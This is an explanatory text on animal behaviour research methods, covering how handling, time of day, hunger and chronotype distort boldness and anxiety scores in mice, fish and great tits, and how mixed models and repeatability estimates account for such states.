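Measuring how long a mouse needs to recover from being lifted would require keeping the lift the same and varying only the wait before the test, perhaps from zero to 90 minutes. None of these experiments did that, so the length of a settling period is partly guesswork.

The closest comparison comes from later experiments by Henderson and colleagues on most of the same mice. They offered the mice a hand soon after an injection or a short anaesthesia, and again the next day. Tunnel-handled mice spent more time with the hand the next day, which suggests that the procedure had made them warier of it for a while. But the next day's test followed an ordinary lift, so the two tests differed in the most recent event as well as in the time since the procedure. The "immediate" test also came right after an injection, but 25 to 35 minutes into recovery from anaesthesia.

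Stronger stress can affect behaviour for days. In *Contextual Modulation of Vocal Behavior in Mouse*, mice spent two hours in a restraining jacket on each of three days. A day after the last session, they stayed longer than controls in the dark part of a light-dark box, and the next day they buried more marbles. Both behaviours are common signs of anxiety.

A single stressful episode may be enough to change an animal's score days later. In *Interventions after acute stress prevent its delayed effects on the amygdala*, young rats were immobilised for two hours and took the plus-maze test ten days later. The stressed rats spent 27% of their time on the open arms, compared with 49% for the controls, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The experiment used only 23 rats, but it confirmed earlier reports of the same delayed effect. An ordinary settling period would not remove this effect,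 and a researcher who knew only about the day of the test would probably attribute the low scores to temperament.

*Spleen contributes to restraint stress induced changes in blood leukocytes distribution* reports a different result for mice in the open field. One or seven daily sessions of two-hour restraint had no clear effect on the centre measures, but after 21 sessions the restrained mice spent about 9 seconds in the centre, compared with 19 for the controls. The contrast with the rats could come from the species, the test or the delay before testing, but it does show that the length of a stressful event is a poor guide to how long its effects will last.

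Routine tail lifts might also produce lasting stress, though the evidence is thin. Sensini, Inta and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of handling technique and handling frequency on laboratory mouse welfare*, handled 64 mice either daily or weekly. Tail-handled males floated motionless for longer in a forced swim test, which some researchers read as despair. Males with daily tail lifts also dug less food out of a bottle, a sign of poorer wellbeing. Females showed neither effect, but they had more stress hormone in their droppings after weekly handling than after daily handling. Each combination of sex, method and frequency had only eight mice, so the differences between the sexes need to be confirmed by repeating the experiment.

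### The person doing the test

Hurst and West found that the handling method made a clear difference to how mice behaved, but the handler did not. They had eight people each handle one cage of mice per method, and compared their results with those of a ninth person who handled many cages. Two of the eight had never handled rodents before, but experience didn't predict the results.

This is reassuring about untrained staff, but testing one cage per person and method can reveal only large differences between people. The handlers also wore coats that smelled of mice and rubbed their gloves in soiled bedding before each session, which may have hidden differences in personal scent that would matter in another laboratory. Ueno and colleagues mention earlier reports that male experimenters cause stress in rodents and that rodents' responses to pain depend on the experimenter's sex. A single researcher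 who tests every animal avoids differences between handlers, but can't tell whether someone else would get a different average score.

### Signs that the score reflects the pick-up

To separate the effect of the last lift from that of earlier handling, an experimenter can routinely handle some mice by the tail and others with a tunnel, then deliver half of each group to the maze by each method. If the scores depend on the delivery method, they mostly reflect momentary alarm. If they depend on the earlier handling, they reflect a learned fear. Neither result would describe the temperament the mice had before anyone handled them.

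Behavior during the test can also reveal the effect of being picked up. A difference that appears only in the first minute, or depends on where the experimenter puts the mouse down, probably reflects arrival more than a lasting fear of open spaces. Scores that vary with the handler, the length of the chase or the order in which the mice left the cage are also suspect.

Meyer and colleagues offered their mice a gloved hand and, separately, a cotton swab with an unfamiliar baking scent. Tail-handled C57BL/6J mice spent less time investigating each than tunnel-handled ones did. This looks more like general caution than a specific fear of hands, although a person stood at the cage and held the swab each time.

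Willingness to approach a hand cannot replace the maze score, because a mouse that readily climbs onto its carrier may be no bolder on the maze. In *The effects of handling on mouse behavior*, Bodnar, Makowska and colleagues (2025) carried mice in cupped hands, tunnels or upturned plastic huts. In a one-minute test, hut-handled mice spent about 42 seconds with the handler and hut, while cupped mice spent about 33 seconds with the handler. Time on the maze's open arms did not clearly differ, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

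Retesting may not expose the problem, just as it wouldn't for animals that are hungry at every test, because a mouse that is good at dodging hands may be chased for a long time before each test. Dodging may well be part of its temperament, but the maze is meant to measure fear of open spaces. If the mouse's rank changes once all the animals are used to a tunnel and are carried to the maze in one, much of its original score was a reaction to being caught.

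## How much time of day changes the score

Mice are active at night, but most laboratories test them during the day, when they would normally be asleep. Results vary widely between experiments that compare the two. In one, mice tested at night moved nearly two standard deviations more than mice tested by day, while in another there was no clear difference. The lighting in the test room probably explains much of this variation.

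### The internal clock

A mouse without any cues to the time of day still sleeps and wakes in a regular cycle, because it has an internal clock. *Monitoring daytime differences in moderate intensity exercise capacity using treadmill test* gives a cycle of about 23.7 hours for C57BL/6J mice, a very common laboratory strain. Light resets the master clock in the brain every day, which keeps the mouse's cycle matched to day and night. Biologists call a cue that resets the clock a zeitgeber, German for "time giver".

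An animal's position in this cycle is its circadian phase. Researchers usually describe it in zeitgeber time (ZT), the number of hours since the lights came on. With twelve hours of light a day, the lights go off at ZT12, and ZT14 is two hours into the dark. A laboratory that turns its lights on at 10 p.m. and off at 10 a.m. can test mice at ZT14 by testing them at noon.

Few laboratories seem to do this. The review *Animal models in psychedelic research* counted 266 rodent studies, of which 158 used a standard light cycle, 37 used a reversed one and 71 did not report the cycle. Researchers who used a standard cycle probably tested by day. They do so mainly for convenience, but there is also a methodological reason. *Roadbumps at the Crossroads of Integrating Behavioral and In Vitro Approaches* describes the light phase as the norm for testing anxiety together with learning, and recommends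 a well-lit arena because animals avoid open areas more strongly in bright light.

A mouse tested in its resting phase may also have just been woken, and it may have eaten little for several hours, since mice feed mostly at night. The stress hormone corticosterone rises during the day and falls at night, according to Saré, Lemons and Smith (2021), in *Behavior Testing in Rodents*. Zebrafish are active by day, and *Advances in Zebrafish as a Comprehensive Model of Mental Disorders* recommends testing them for anxiety five to eight hours after lights on, which is the middle of a mouse's rest.

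### Separating the clock from the light

Light also affects behaviour directly, whatever the phase of the animal's body clock. *Nighttime Light Hurts Mammalian Physiology* explains that light at night makes nocturnal rodents move less but arouses those active by day. Saré and colleagues report that mice keep closer to the walls of an open field in bright light than in dim light. An experimenter who tests some mice by day under white lamps and others at night under dim red ones has changed both the time of day and the lighting.

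Suppose mice spend 20 seconds in the centre by day in bright light and 40 seconds at night in dim light. To explain the extra 20 seconds, the experimenter needs two more groups, one tested by day in dim light and the other at night in bright light. If the first group spends 35 seconds in the centre and the second spends 25, then dim light adds 15 seconds and night adds 5. Using the same light for every test would also isolate the effect of time of day, but only for that level of light.

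Even then, mice tested by day come from a bright room and those tested at night from a dark one. Researchers can remove this difference by also keeping the mice in constant dim light before the test. The animals' internal clock keeps running, so any remaining difference between test times comes from their internal cycle, including sleep.

### Opposite rhythms in the maze and the open field

Nakano, Shimizu and colleagues (2016) used this method in *SCOP/PHLPP1β in the basolateral amygdala regulates circadian expression of mouse anxiety-like behavior*. They tested 24 male mice under an ordinary light-dark cycle and 76 in constant dim light, each at one of four or eight times of day. The mice spent five minutes in the elevated plus maze or the open field, always in very dim light (about 4 lux). The experimenters had handled them daily for more than a week and let them walk into the apparatus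 from an open palm, so rough pick-up is unlikely to explain the results.

In constant dim light there is no lights-on time to count from, so the researchers had to predict each mouse's phase. Their mice had a cycle of about 25 hours in these conditions, so the subjective day, the part of the cycle when the lights would normally be on, started about an hour later each day. The published standard error, from six mice, implies that individual cycle lengths had a standard deviation of only about ten minutes. The researchers tested on the second day, so the mice's phases had little time to diverge. After two weeks, the same differences would have added up to more than two hours.

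Anxiety followed a daily rhythm in both tests, but the rhythms were almost opposite. On the plus maze, the mice's avoidance of the open arms peaked early in the night and was lowest early in the day. In the open field, their avoidance of the centre peaked early in the day and was lowest early in the night. The patterns were similar with and without the light-dark cycle, which is good evidence that the internal clock produces them. The number of arm entries on the maze did not clearly change with the hour. The distance travelled in the open field changed with the hour only in mice living under the light-dark cycle.

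Only 6 to 12 mice were tested at each time, but the day-night difference on the maze appeared again in three separate sets of control mice. All of these mice came from the same laboratory, however. Each mouse was tested at only one time of day, so the experiment shows that the average score changes but not whether individual mice keep their rank.

Opposite rhythms can distort the correlation between two tests. Suppose that maze and open-field scores, both arranged so that higher means bolder, have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.4 when everyone is tested at the same hour. An experimenter then tests half the mice early in the day and half early in the night, and the hour shifts the scores by one standard deviation in opposite directions. This adds 0.25 to each variance and subtracts 0.25 from the covariance, so

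**correlation = (0.4 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.12**

The two tests would seem to have almost nothing in common, even though the mice's temperaments had not changed. If the time of day had shifted both scores in the same direction, the correlation would have risen to 0.52 (0.65/1.25).

### What the amygdala experiment adds

To find the cause, Nakano and colleagues first studied mice that lacked *Bmal1*, a gene the clock needs, in much of the forebrain. The master clock still worked, and the mice slept and woke normally, but their anxiety stayed high early in the day and early in the night. The rhythm in test scores therefore depends on local clocks as well as the master clock.

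The signalling protein SCOP peaks early in the night in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in anxiety. Mice are most anxious on the maze at the same time. The researchers next used a virus to remove the gene for SCOP from this region in adult mice. The treated mice entered the open arms about as readily at night as by day, while mice given a control virus still showed the usual difference. SCOP in the amygdala is therefore a likely cause of the maze rhythm, since removing it changed the score at the predicted time without changing the total number of arm entries.

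The same treatment had no significant effect in the open field, and the researchers conclude that another brain region controls that rhythm. That is plausible, but the groups had only six to eight mice. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference exceeds about one and a half standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a moderate effect.

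The time of day can also determine whether a gene appears to affect anxiety. Mice lacking SCOP throughout the forebrain had low anxiety in both tests at both times. They would stand out from ordinary mice on the maze at night, but hardly by day, when ordinary mice are also least anxious there. They would stand out in the open field by day. A researcher who ran only the plus maze in the morning might conclude that the gene doesn't affect anxiety.

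### Two studies that disagree

Santos, Bever and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer and cancer survival modulates brain and behavior in a time-of-day-dependent manner*, found much larger effects in the open field. Their female BALB/c mice had tumours, had recovered from tumour removal, or had undergone only sham surgery. The researchers tested half of each group at 7 a.m., five hours after lights on, and the other half at 5 p.m., an hour after lights off.

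The mice tested in the dark moved more and used the centre more. With roughly 64 mice in total, the formula used earlier for handling, 2 × √(F/N), gives a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations for movement and 1.1 for centre use. Both differences are larger than most of the handling effects. But the mice were tested under white overhead lights by day and under dim red light or none at night, so time of day may account for only part of the difference. Roedel, Storch and colleagues (2006) found in *Effects of light or dark phase testing on behavioural and cognitive performance* that mice of another strain were less inhibited at night, but their experiment has the same problem, because they used white light by day and red light at night.

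In *Influence of diurnal phase on behavioral tests of sensorimotor performance, anxiety, learning*, Tsao, Flint and Huang (2022) kept the light at 400 lux for every open-field test. They tested 12 mice two hours after lights on and 12 others two hours after lights off, then repeated all the tests three months later. Neither distance travelled nor time in the centre differed significantly between the two groups on either occasion.

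| | Nakano and colleagues | Santos and colleagues | Tsao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain and sex | C57BL/6J, male | BALB/c, female | C57BL/6, both sexes |
| Mice per test time | 6 to 12 | About 32 | 12 |
| Light in the open field | About 4 lux at all times | White by day, dim red or none at night | 400 lux at all times |
| Centre as a share of the floor | 30% | 6% | 44% |
| Movement at night | No clear change in constant dim light | Much more | No clear change |
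| Use of the centre at night | More | More | No clear change |

Sample size cannot explain the disagreement about movement, because with 12 mice per group, Tsao and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. But they had about a one in four chance of missing a difference of 1.1 standard deviations in centre use, and the difference they found at the first test, though not significant, was about 0.7. Their result is therefore weak evidence that time of day has no effect on centre use.

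Lighting is the most convincing explanation for the gap in movement. Bright light makes nocturnal rodents move less, so testing at 400 lux could have removed the extra activity that mice would otherwise show at night. Tsao and colleagues say that dim red light might have given different results. This explanation also fits the results of Nakano and colleagues, who used dim light throughout and found a change in centre time without a clear change in movement.

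However, the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. BALB/c mice are more anxious than C57BL/6 mice, and all the mice in the cancer study had recently had surgery. The small central square in that study and the large central circle in the 2022 study may not measure exactly the same behaviour. None of the three studies tested one strain in both phases under both bright and dim light, the comparison needed to separate these explanations.

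### Differences that appeared at the retest

Tsao and colleagues did find differences at the retest in two other tests. In the elevated O-maze, a ring-shaped version of the plus maze, the mice tested at night travelled about 1.1 standard deviations less than those tested by day. They also tended to spend less time on its open sections, though this difference was not quite significant. In the light-dark box, the night-tested mice spent about 0.9 standard deviations less time in the lit part.

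Nakano and colleagues found more caution at night on the plus maze, and Tsao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which time of day affected results in the light-dark box but not in the open field. The pattern may therefore be real. But the p-values were 0.01 and 0.036 in an experiment with many measures, and neither would pass the stricter threshold the researchers used when comparing the sexes.

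It is also unclear why the differences appeared only at the second test. The mice were older by then, but they had also been through the first round, which included electric shocks in two learning tests. When they returned to one of the shock chambers three months later, those tested at night froze more before any new shock. The night-tested mice may have remembered the first round better and become warier of being tested. In that case, the retest measured learned fear more than a daily rhythm in anxiety.

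### The best hour depends on the comparison

A correction that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for the hour works only if the hour affects all animals equally. *Early bird or night owl* reports that time of day affected several mouse strains differently. The strains differed on almost every measure during the resting phase, and somewhat less at the peak of night-time activity. At a time of intermediate activity during the night, the researchers found no differences between strains, and the averages even tended in the opposite direction.

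Neither day nor night is reliably better for revealing differences. Saré and colleagues describe research in which strains differed in the open field only during the active phase and in a pain test only during the resting phase. In the cancer study, mice that had had tumours moved less than the controls, but mainly at night, perhaps because all the mice moved too little by day to differ much. These studies compared groups, but the ranking of individuals could also change with the time of day. Two mice with equal scores in the morning might differ clearly after dark, and testing both at ten in the morning would miss the difference.

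### Early and late risers

Some individual animals are also consistently earlier or later than others, a tendency biologists call a chronotype. *Female chronotype is not related to annual and lifetime reproductive success* describes one possible cause: internal clocks run at slightly different speeds, and animals with shorter cycles tend to become active earlier.

*Repeatability of circadian behavioural variation revealed in free-ranging marine fish* (Alós, Martorell-Barceló and Campos-Candela, 2017) used acoustic tags to record when wild pearly razorfish, which bury themselves in the sand at night, came out each morning. In 148 days of data from 14 fish, the repeatability of waking time was 0.40, close to the average for animal behaviour. It was 0.30 for the start of rest and 0.49 for the duration of rest.

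Based on the published variances, the fish's typical waking times had a standard deviation of about 46 minutes between individuals, and a given fish's waking time varied by about 57 minutes from day to day. If waking times follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen fish differ in their typical waking time by 52 minutes on average. The fish emerged about two hours after sunrise on average, so if an experimenter tested them all at that hour, some would have been awake for some time and others would be barely awake.

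Great tits have early and late risers too. Strauß, Tomotani and colleagues (2026), in *Female chronotype relates to lay date but not fitness*, put temperature loggers in nests on a Dutch island and used the drop in temperature to detect when each female first left in the morning. They compared her with the other females on the same date:

**standardised onset = (her time − mean time that day) / standard deviation that day**

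If the average female leaves at 6:00 and the standard deviation is 25 minutes, a female that leaves at 5:35 scores −1. The researchers scored each female against the average because weather and day length affect all the birds, and because the birds' mornings don't get earlier as fast as sunrise does in spring. Earlier studies of great tits found that the repeatability of daily timing was between 0.13 and 0.54, so a bird's chronotype may be a weak tendency, a fairly strong habit, or something in between.

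Where an animal lives can also affect when its day starts. *Urban effects on timing and variability of diel activity* reports that urban robins and blackbirds started their day about half an hour earlier than those in forests. If researchers compare the boldness of urban and forest birds at the same hour, the urban birds will have been awake longer.

### When chronotype looks like boldness

Suppose an animal becomes five points bolder with each hour after waking. If one animal always wakes at 5 a.m. and another at 7 a.m., and the experimenter tests both at 8 a.m., the early riser scores ten points higher every time. Repeating the test at 8 a.m. makes this difference look more reliable, as it did with the animals that were always hungry. Randomising the test hour wouldn't remove the difference either if boldness keeps rising steadily, because the early riser would still have been awake two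 hours longer on average.

If animals' waking times varied as much as the razorfish's, the same slope would add lasting differences between individuals with a standard deviation of about four points. That is modest if temperament itself has a standard deviation of ten, since the variances would be about 15 and 100. The effect would be much larger at an hour when behaviour changes quickly, such as around dawn for a bird or lights off for a mouse. Laboratory mice probably vary less in waking time than wild fish, because they are often inbred and live under the same lamps, but none of the mouse experiments above measured this.

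Chronotype might also be part of temperament. Alós and colleagues found no significant correlation between a fish's daily timing and how far it typically swam, and they propose that timing is an independent dimension of personality. But they studied only fourteen fish, too few to rule out a moderate link, and distance swum is not a measure of boldness. *Population-, sex- and individual level divergence in life-history and activity patterns* cites an experiment in which zebrafish that took more risks also had stronger daily rhythms. In such fish, the difference between bold and shy individuals could grow and shrink over the day.

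An experimenter can check for the problem by recording when each animal becomes active in its home cage and comparing those times with the boldness scores. If the early risers score higher when all the animals are tested at eight o'clock, but not when each is tested three hours after it wakes, the original ranking partly reflected how long each animal had been awake.

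## Fixing, randomising or recording the state at test

Researchers can deal with hunger, handling and time of day by putting every animal in the same state before its test, assigning states at random, or measuring the state and allowing for it in the analysis. Many experiments combine these methods. For example, an experimenter might feed all the birds an hour before testing, draw lots for the test order, and record when each test began.

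### Fixing the state

Fixing the state means testing every animal at the same hour, with the same time since its last meal and the same settling period. If this works, the state adds the same amount to every score, so the remaining differences come from temperament and error.

If all the animals are tested in the same state, their scores describe them in that state only. *Context dependency of trait repeatability and its relevance for management and conservation* reports that food shortage can widen the differences in risk-taking between fish. In sea bass, these differences seemed to persist through a week without food. A researcher might therefore pick out the same bold fish in either state, but still get a higher repeatability (R) from hungry ones. Similarly, Nakagawa and colleagues point out that testing only at midday can give an R that is too high for anyone interested in the whole day,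 because the scores leave out how each animal changes between noon and night.

Animals treated the same way may also differ in hunger. *The role of nutritional state in the relationship between standard metabolic rate* describes an experiment in which young sea bass went seven days without food. The fish with higher metabolic rates lost mass faster and, after the fast, moved more between the covered and open parts of their tank. Metabolic rate and activity had been unrelated before the fast. *Does individual variation in metabolic phenotype predict fish behaviour and performance?* reports that the sticklebacks that lost the most mass without food also showed the largest drop in the time they took to leave cover after a fright.

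If each fish's metabolic rate is fairly constant, the same fish will be hungriest after every fast of the same length, so a strict fasting rule can produce a lasting difference in hunger that looks like a difference in boldness. Shorter fasts probably carry less of this risk. In *Routine metabolic rate is not associated with boldness in zebrafish*, a 16-hour fast, created by skipping the morning feed, lowered metabolic rate but had no clear effect on how far the fish stayed from the bottom of the tank. It did seem to change how far one strain kept from the centre.

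### Randomising the state

An experimenter can instead randomise each animal's feeding time, test hour or handler, and randomise again for every retest. No animal is then more likely than another to be hungry or sleepy, so these states don't create lasting differences between individuals' scores.

Testing animals in the order they come out of the cage is a poor substitute for randomising the order. Dingemanse (2003), in *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment*, mentions research on sunfish and bighorn sheep that measured boldness by how readily the animals entered a trap. If bold animals are easier to catch, testing in order of capture means that they are tested at the earliest hours.

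Randomising doesn't reduce the noise that state adds to each score, and chance can leave the groups uneven. If each animal is tested twice and a coin toss decides whether each test is in the morning or the afternoon, about half the animals will have both tests at the same time of day.

A balanced plan avoids this by giving every animal one morning and one afternoon test, in random order. The hour then affects every animal's average equally. The analyst must still include the hour in the statistical model, because it always raises one of an animal's scores and lowers the other. With a trait variance of 0.4, a state variance of 0.3 and an error variance of 0.3, the raw scores would correlate at only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, compared with 0.4 if independent coin tosses decided the hour of each test.

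### Recording the state

Recording the state lets the analyst estimate how much it changes the score and subtract that amount. This is especially useful with wild animals, whose lives the experimenter can't control, but it requires a good measure of the state. Hours since the last meal are easy to record but don't show how quickly each animal uses up its food. Body weight is ambiguous because a heavy animal may be large rather than well fed. The weight an animal has lost since its last meal is probably a better measure of its hunger.

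Dividing each score by body weight can create differences between individuals that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Wilson simulated 1,000 data sets, each with four measurements of 100 animals. The animals differed in the simulated trait only because they differed in mass. When he divided the trait by mass, the median R was 0.40, and the differences between individuals were statistically significant in every data set. When he instead included mass in the statistical model as a covariate, the median R was 0.007.

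### How the great tit researchers did it

Dingemanse and his colleagues both fixed and recorded the birds' state in a study of wild great tits, first published in 2002. They caught 1,070 birds in two Dutch woods between 1998 and 2001 and brought them to a laboratory in darkened boxes within an hour and a half. Each bird had its own cage, with mealworms and as much seed and water as it wanted. They tested almost all the birds the next morning and released them near their capture sites 14 to 24 hours after catching them.

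The tests took place between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., starting at least an hour after sunrise so that the birds had time to eat. The experimenter got each bird into the test room without picking it up, by darkening the cage with a curtain, opening a sliding door into the lit room and briefly lifting the curtain so that the bird flew in. The room held five artificial trees, and the score was the number of flights and hops in the first two minutes. The researchers chose this measure because 48% of the birds did not reach the fifth tree within ten minutes, so timing how long they took to reach it would have given almost half of them the same score.

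This procedure gave every bird the same chance to eat but did not ensure that they were equally hungry. A bird that was too frightened to eat in a strange cage would have started its test hungrier than the others. On average, the birds lost about 0.9 g between arrival and departure, a normal overnight loss for a great tit.

The researchers recorded other conditions, including the date, each bird's weight on arrival, how they had caught it, and how long after sunrise the test began. They used the 218 birds tested twice to estimate the effect of each condition. Their statistical model gave every bird its own baseline, so the estimates came only from changes between a bird's first and second tests.

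The season of a test can affect the score. Among first tests, scores rose from July to the following June, and the date accounted for about 17% of the variance. Individual birds in the larger wood also showed a clear seasonal change, so the rise did not come only from different birds being caught in different months. The birds also explored faster in their second test, especially if it came soon after the first.

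Neither weight nor hour had a clear effect in the larger wood, but this is weak evidence that hunger and time of day don't matter. The birds were weighed on arrival, and many had eaten before they were tested. All the tests fell within the same six hours of the day. In the smaller wood, the effect of the hour differed between males and females, but only 33 birds there had two tests, so this may be a chance result.

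The researchers used the estimates to correct every score:

**corrected score = measured score − sum of (coefficient × recorded value) + 10**

If scores rise by 0.02 movements per day after 30 June, a bird that makes 20 movements on day 200 gets a corrected score of 20 − 4 + 10 = 26. The constant 10 raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between birds.

With these corrections, repeatability in the larger wood was 0.48 for males and 0.27 for females. In the smaller wood it was 0.46 for 22 males and 0.66 for 11 females. The four values did not differ significantly. *Variation in personality and behavioural plasticity across four populations* later used a similar test room in four European populations and found values between 0.34 and 0.42. This suggests that moderate repeatability is typical of the test, not just of the Dutch woods.

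### Adjusted repeatability and the mixed model

Biologists now usually estimate the effect of a recorded state at the same time as the differences between individuals. The older practice was to correct the scores first and then calculate R, which Wilson considers no longer statistically justifiable. One problem is that R is then calculated as if the correction were exact, when it is an estimate.

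The one-step method uses a mixed model. For one recorded state, the model is

**score = population mean + b × recorded state + individual's deviation + residual**

The coefficient b is the change in score for each unit of the state, such as an hour without food. It is a fixed effect, meaning it has the same value for every animal. The individual deviations are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution whose variance it estimates. The model is called "mixed" because it contains both kinds of effect, and it works even if some animals have more tests than others.

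Adjusted repeatability leaves out the variance due to the recorded state:

**adjusted R = individual variance / (individual variance + residual variance)**

To keep the state in the total variance, the analyst adds the variance due to the state (b² × the variance of the recorded state) to the denominator. Nakagawa and colleagues call the result unadjusted repeatability. They warn that many researchers publish the adjusted figure without meaning to, because standard software leaves out the variance from fixed effects.

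The right choice depends on how someone will use the score. An adjusted R suits a laboratory that corrects every score for the hour, or always tests at the same hour. A zookeeper may instead want to know how consistently animals differ throughout the day. In that case, changes over the day make the animals harder to predict, and removing that variance would make them look more predictable than they are. Nakagawa and colleagues call the resulting estimate an "over-adjusted" repeatability.

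### Separating average state from daily deviation

A single coefficient for hunger can mix how an animal's behaviour changes when it is hungrier than usual with how usually hungry animals differ from usually well-fed ones.

Suppose animal A is tested two and four hours after eating and scores 51 and 55 for boldness. Animal B is tested eight and ten hours after eating and scores 45 and 49. Each animal gains two points for every extra hour without food. But B, which usually goes longer without food, is less bold on average, perhaps because it is timid and others keep it away from the feeder. A straight line fitted to all four scores therefore has a slope of −0.7, which makes it look as if hunger makes animals shyer.

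Correcting with that slope would widen the gap between each animal's two scores from 4 points to 5.4 and shrink the gap between the animals' averages from 6 points to 1.8. R would fall because the correction has the wrong sign for changes within each animal.

Researchers often assume that a mixed model avoids this problem because it allows for differences between individuals. As van de Pol and Wright (2009), in *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models*, explain, it allows for differences in the animals' scores, but not automatically for differences in their usual states. Their solution, long familiar in the social sciences, is to split the recorded state into two parts with separate coefficients:

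**score = constant + b(within) × (state at test − animal's average state) + b(between) × animal's average state + individual's deviation + residual**

Animal A averages three hours without food, so its deviations are −1 and +1 hours. Animal B averages nine hours and has the same deviations. The within-animal coefficient is +2, because each animal's score rises by two points for each extra hour without food. The between-animal coefficient is −1, because B's average score is six points lower than A's and its average time without food is six hours longer.

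Van de Pol and Wright simulated data for 50 subjects with five observations each, using four combinations of coefficients:

| True coefficients (within, between) | Estimate with one coefficient | Separate estimates (within, between) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, 1 | 1.04 | 1.11, 0.99 |
| 0, 2 | 1.07 | 0.25, 2.09 |
| 2, 0 | 1.01 | 1.83, −0.05 |
| −1, 1 | −0.21 | −1.12, 0.93 |

The single coefficient was almost the same in the first three cases, although the underlying relationships differed completely. In the last case it was not statistically significant, because two real effects in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The separate estimates were close to the true values in every case.

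The analyst can check whether one coefficient is enough by including both the state at test and the animal's average state in the model. The coefficient for the average equals the between-animal effect minus the within-animal effect. If it is close to zero and precisely estimated, a single coefficient is enough.

*Collision between biological process and statistical analysis revealed by mean-centering* (2020) points out that the method assumes an animal responds to the deviation from its own average, not to the absolute level. This may be reasonable for an animal used to long gaps between meals, but less so if behaviour depends directly on how much energy the animal has left. An average from only two tests may also be a poor estimate of an animal's usual state.

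Curved effects need extra care. Hamsters' activity rises and then falls during a fast, so an extra hour without food could have opposite effects on two animals whose average fasting times differ. Plard, Martin and Fay (2021), in *Distinguishing within‐ from between‐individual effects*, cover how to apply the method to quadratic patterns, the simplest kind of curve.

### How leaving out the state can lower or raise R

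The variances used above (0.4 for trait, 0.3 for state and 0.3 for error) show why separating the state matters. In the first column below, each animal's state changes at random from test to test. In the second, each animal is always tested in its own fixed state, for example because the same subordinate animals are hungry every time.

| | State changes between tests | Each animal has its own fixed state |
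|---|---:|---:|
| Variance between individuals | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Variance within individuals | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| R without the state in the model | 0.4/1.0 = 0.40 | 0.7/1.0 = 0.70 |
| Adjusted R | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 |

Leaving the state out lowers R from 0.57 to 0.40 when the state changes between tests, and raises it to 0.70 when each animal stays in the same state across tests. A researcher can't tell from R alone which has happened. Either way, ranking two random animals by one raw score each gives the right order only about 72% of the time. Correcting the scores for state raises this to about 77%, but calculating an adjusted R without correcting the scores does not.

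Fully fixing the state would also give an R of 0.57. An incomplete correction gives an R between the uncorrected value and 0.57. Suppose the measure of hunger captures only half of the state variance, leaving 0.15. If hunger changes between tests, R is 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. If each animal's hunger stays the same across tests, R is (0.4 + 0.15)/0.85, or about 0.65. A fasting rule that leaves the same lasting differences in hunger between animals would also give 0.65.

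The adjustment gives 0.57 only if trait and state are independent. But bold animals may push their way to the food and so be less hungry at every test. If the trait and a fixed state correlate at 0.5, positively or negatively, adjusting for the state also removes a quarter of the trait variance. The remaining trait variance is 0.3, and adjusted R falls to 0.3/0.6 = 0.50. Researchers disagree about whether such adjustment removes a nuisance or part of the temperament itself.

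### What a report must state

A published R is much more useful if the researchers also give the variances behind it. In *The mean matters*, Dochtermann and Royauté (2019) illustrate this with two imaginary populations of unicorns that have the same average aggression and an R of 0.80, even though the unicorns in one population differ far more from each other than those in the other. They recommend publishing the average score and every variance that the model estimates.

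The great tit study gives the total variance for each group, so readers can calculate how much scores varied between birds and within them. In the larger wood, the standard deviation for males was about 5.1 movements between birds and about 5.4 between tests of the same bird. For females, the figures were about 3.9 and 6.4. Females therefore had a lower R both because they differed less from each other and because each behaved less consistently, though the difference in R between the sexes could be due to chance.

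Readers also need to know which conditions the researchers fixed, randomised or recorded, which ones they adjusted for, and the size of each adjustment. For feeding, handling and test hour, a report should state:

- how long before the test each animal last had access to food, and whether that time was the same at every test
- whether the animals ate alone or in a group where some could keep others from the food
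- any recent change in diet, any weight loss before the test, and whether there was food in the test apparatus
- how the handler caught and carried each animal, and whether the same person did so every time
- how long the animal had to settle after capture, transport or a cage change, and any injection, restraint or earlier test in the preceding days
- how the researchers chose the order of testing, including whether they simply took the animals in the order they caught them
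- the clock time of each test, the hours since lights on or sunrise, and the date if the animals live under natural light
- the brightness of the light in the housing and in the test room

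## How often to repeat the test and how far apart

Even when researchers control feeding, handling and test hour, unmeasured states such as a mild infection or a slow change in hormone levels can affect the scores. Repeating the test helps because a trait should outlast these states. But a state that lasts a week will still be present the next day, so scores from consecutive days can agree closely even if the animals have no lasting differences.

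### Why scores from consecutive days agree

Suppose a mouse scores 10 points above its long-run average today, and that on average 60% of any deviation remains a day later. The mouse should then score about 6 points above its average tomorrow, 3.6 the day after, and less than 1 after five days. The share that carries over from one test to the next is the autocorrelation, r, which is 0.6 here. After k tests, the remaining share is r^k.

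If the total variance is 1, the trait contributes R to the correlation between two scores at any gap, because each animal brings the same trait to both tests. The rest of the variance, 1 − R, contributes only as far as the deviations have survived. So

**correlation between tests k steps apart = R + (1 − R) × r^k**

With R = 0.4 and r = 0.6, the correlation falls towards 0.4 as the gap grows:

| Days between tests | Contribution of the trait | Contribution of carried-over deviations | Expected correlation |
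|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If r were 0.76 instead of 0.6, animals with no trait would also show a correlation of 0.76 on consecutive days. A test five days later would help to tell the two cases apart, because the expected correlation would be about 0.25 without a trait and 0.45 with one.

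The formula assumes that everything apart from the trait fades at the same rate. But some of it is measurement error, which doesn't carry over at all, and this can hide a very slow state. Suppose that R is 0.4 and that the remaining variance is half error and half a state of which 90% carries over each day. The correlation on consecutive days is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67. A population without measurement error and with r = 0.45 would give the same figure. After five days, the correlation is still 0.58 in the population with the slow state, but 0.41 in the other. Researchers therefore need to test at least three different gaps to work out how long to wait, since one gap can't show how quickly the correlation falls.

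### Autocorrelation in guppies and mice

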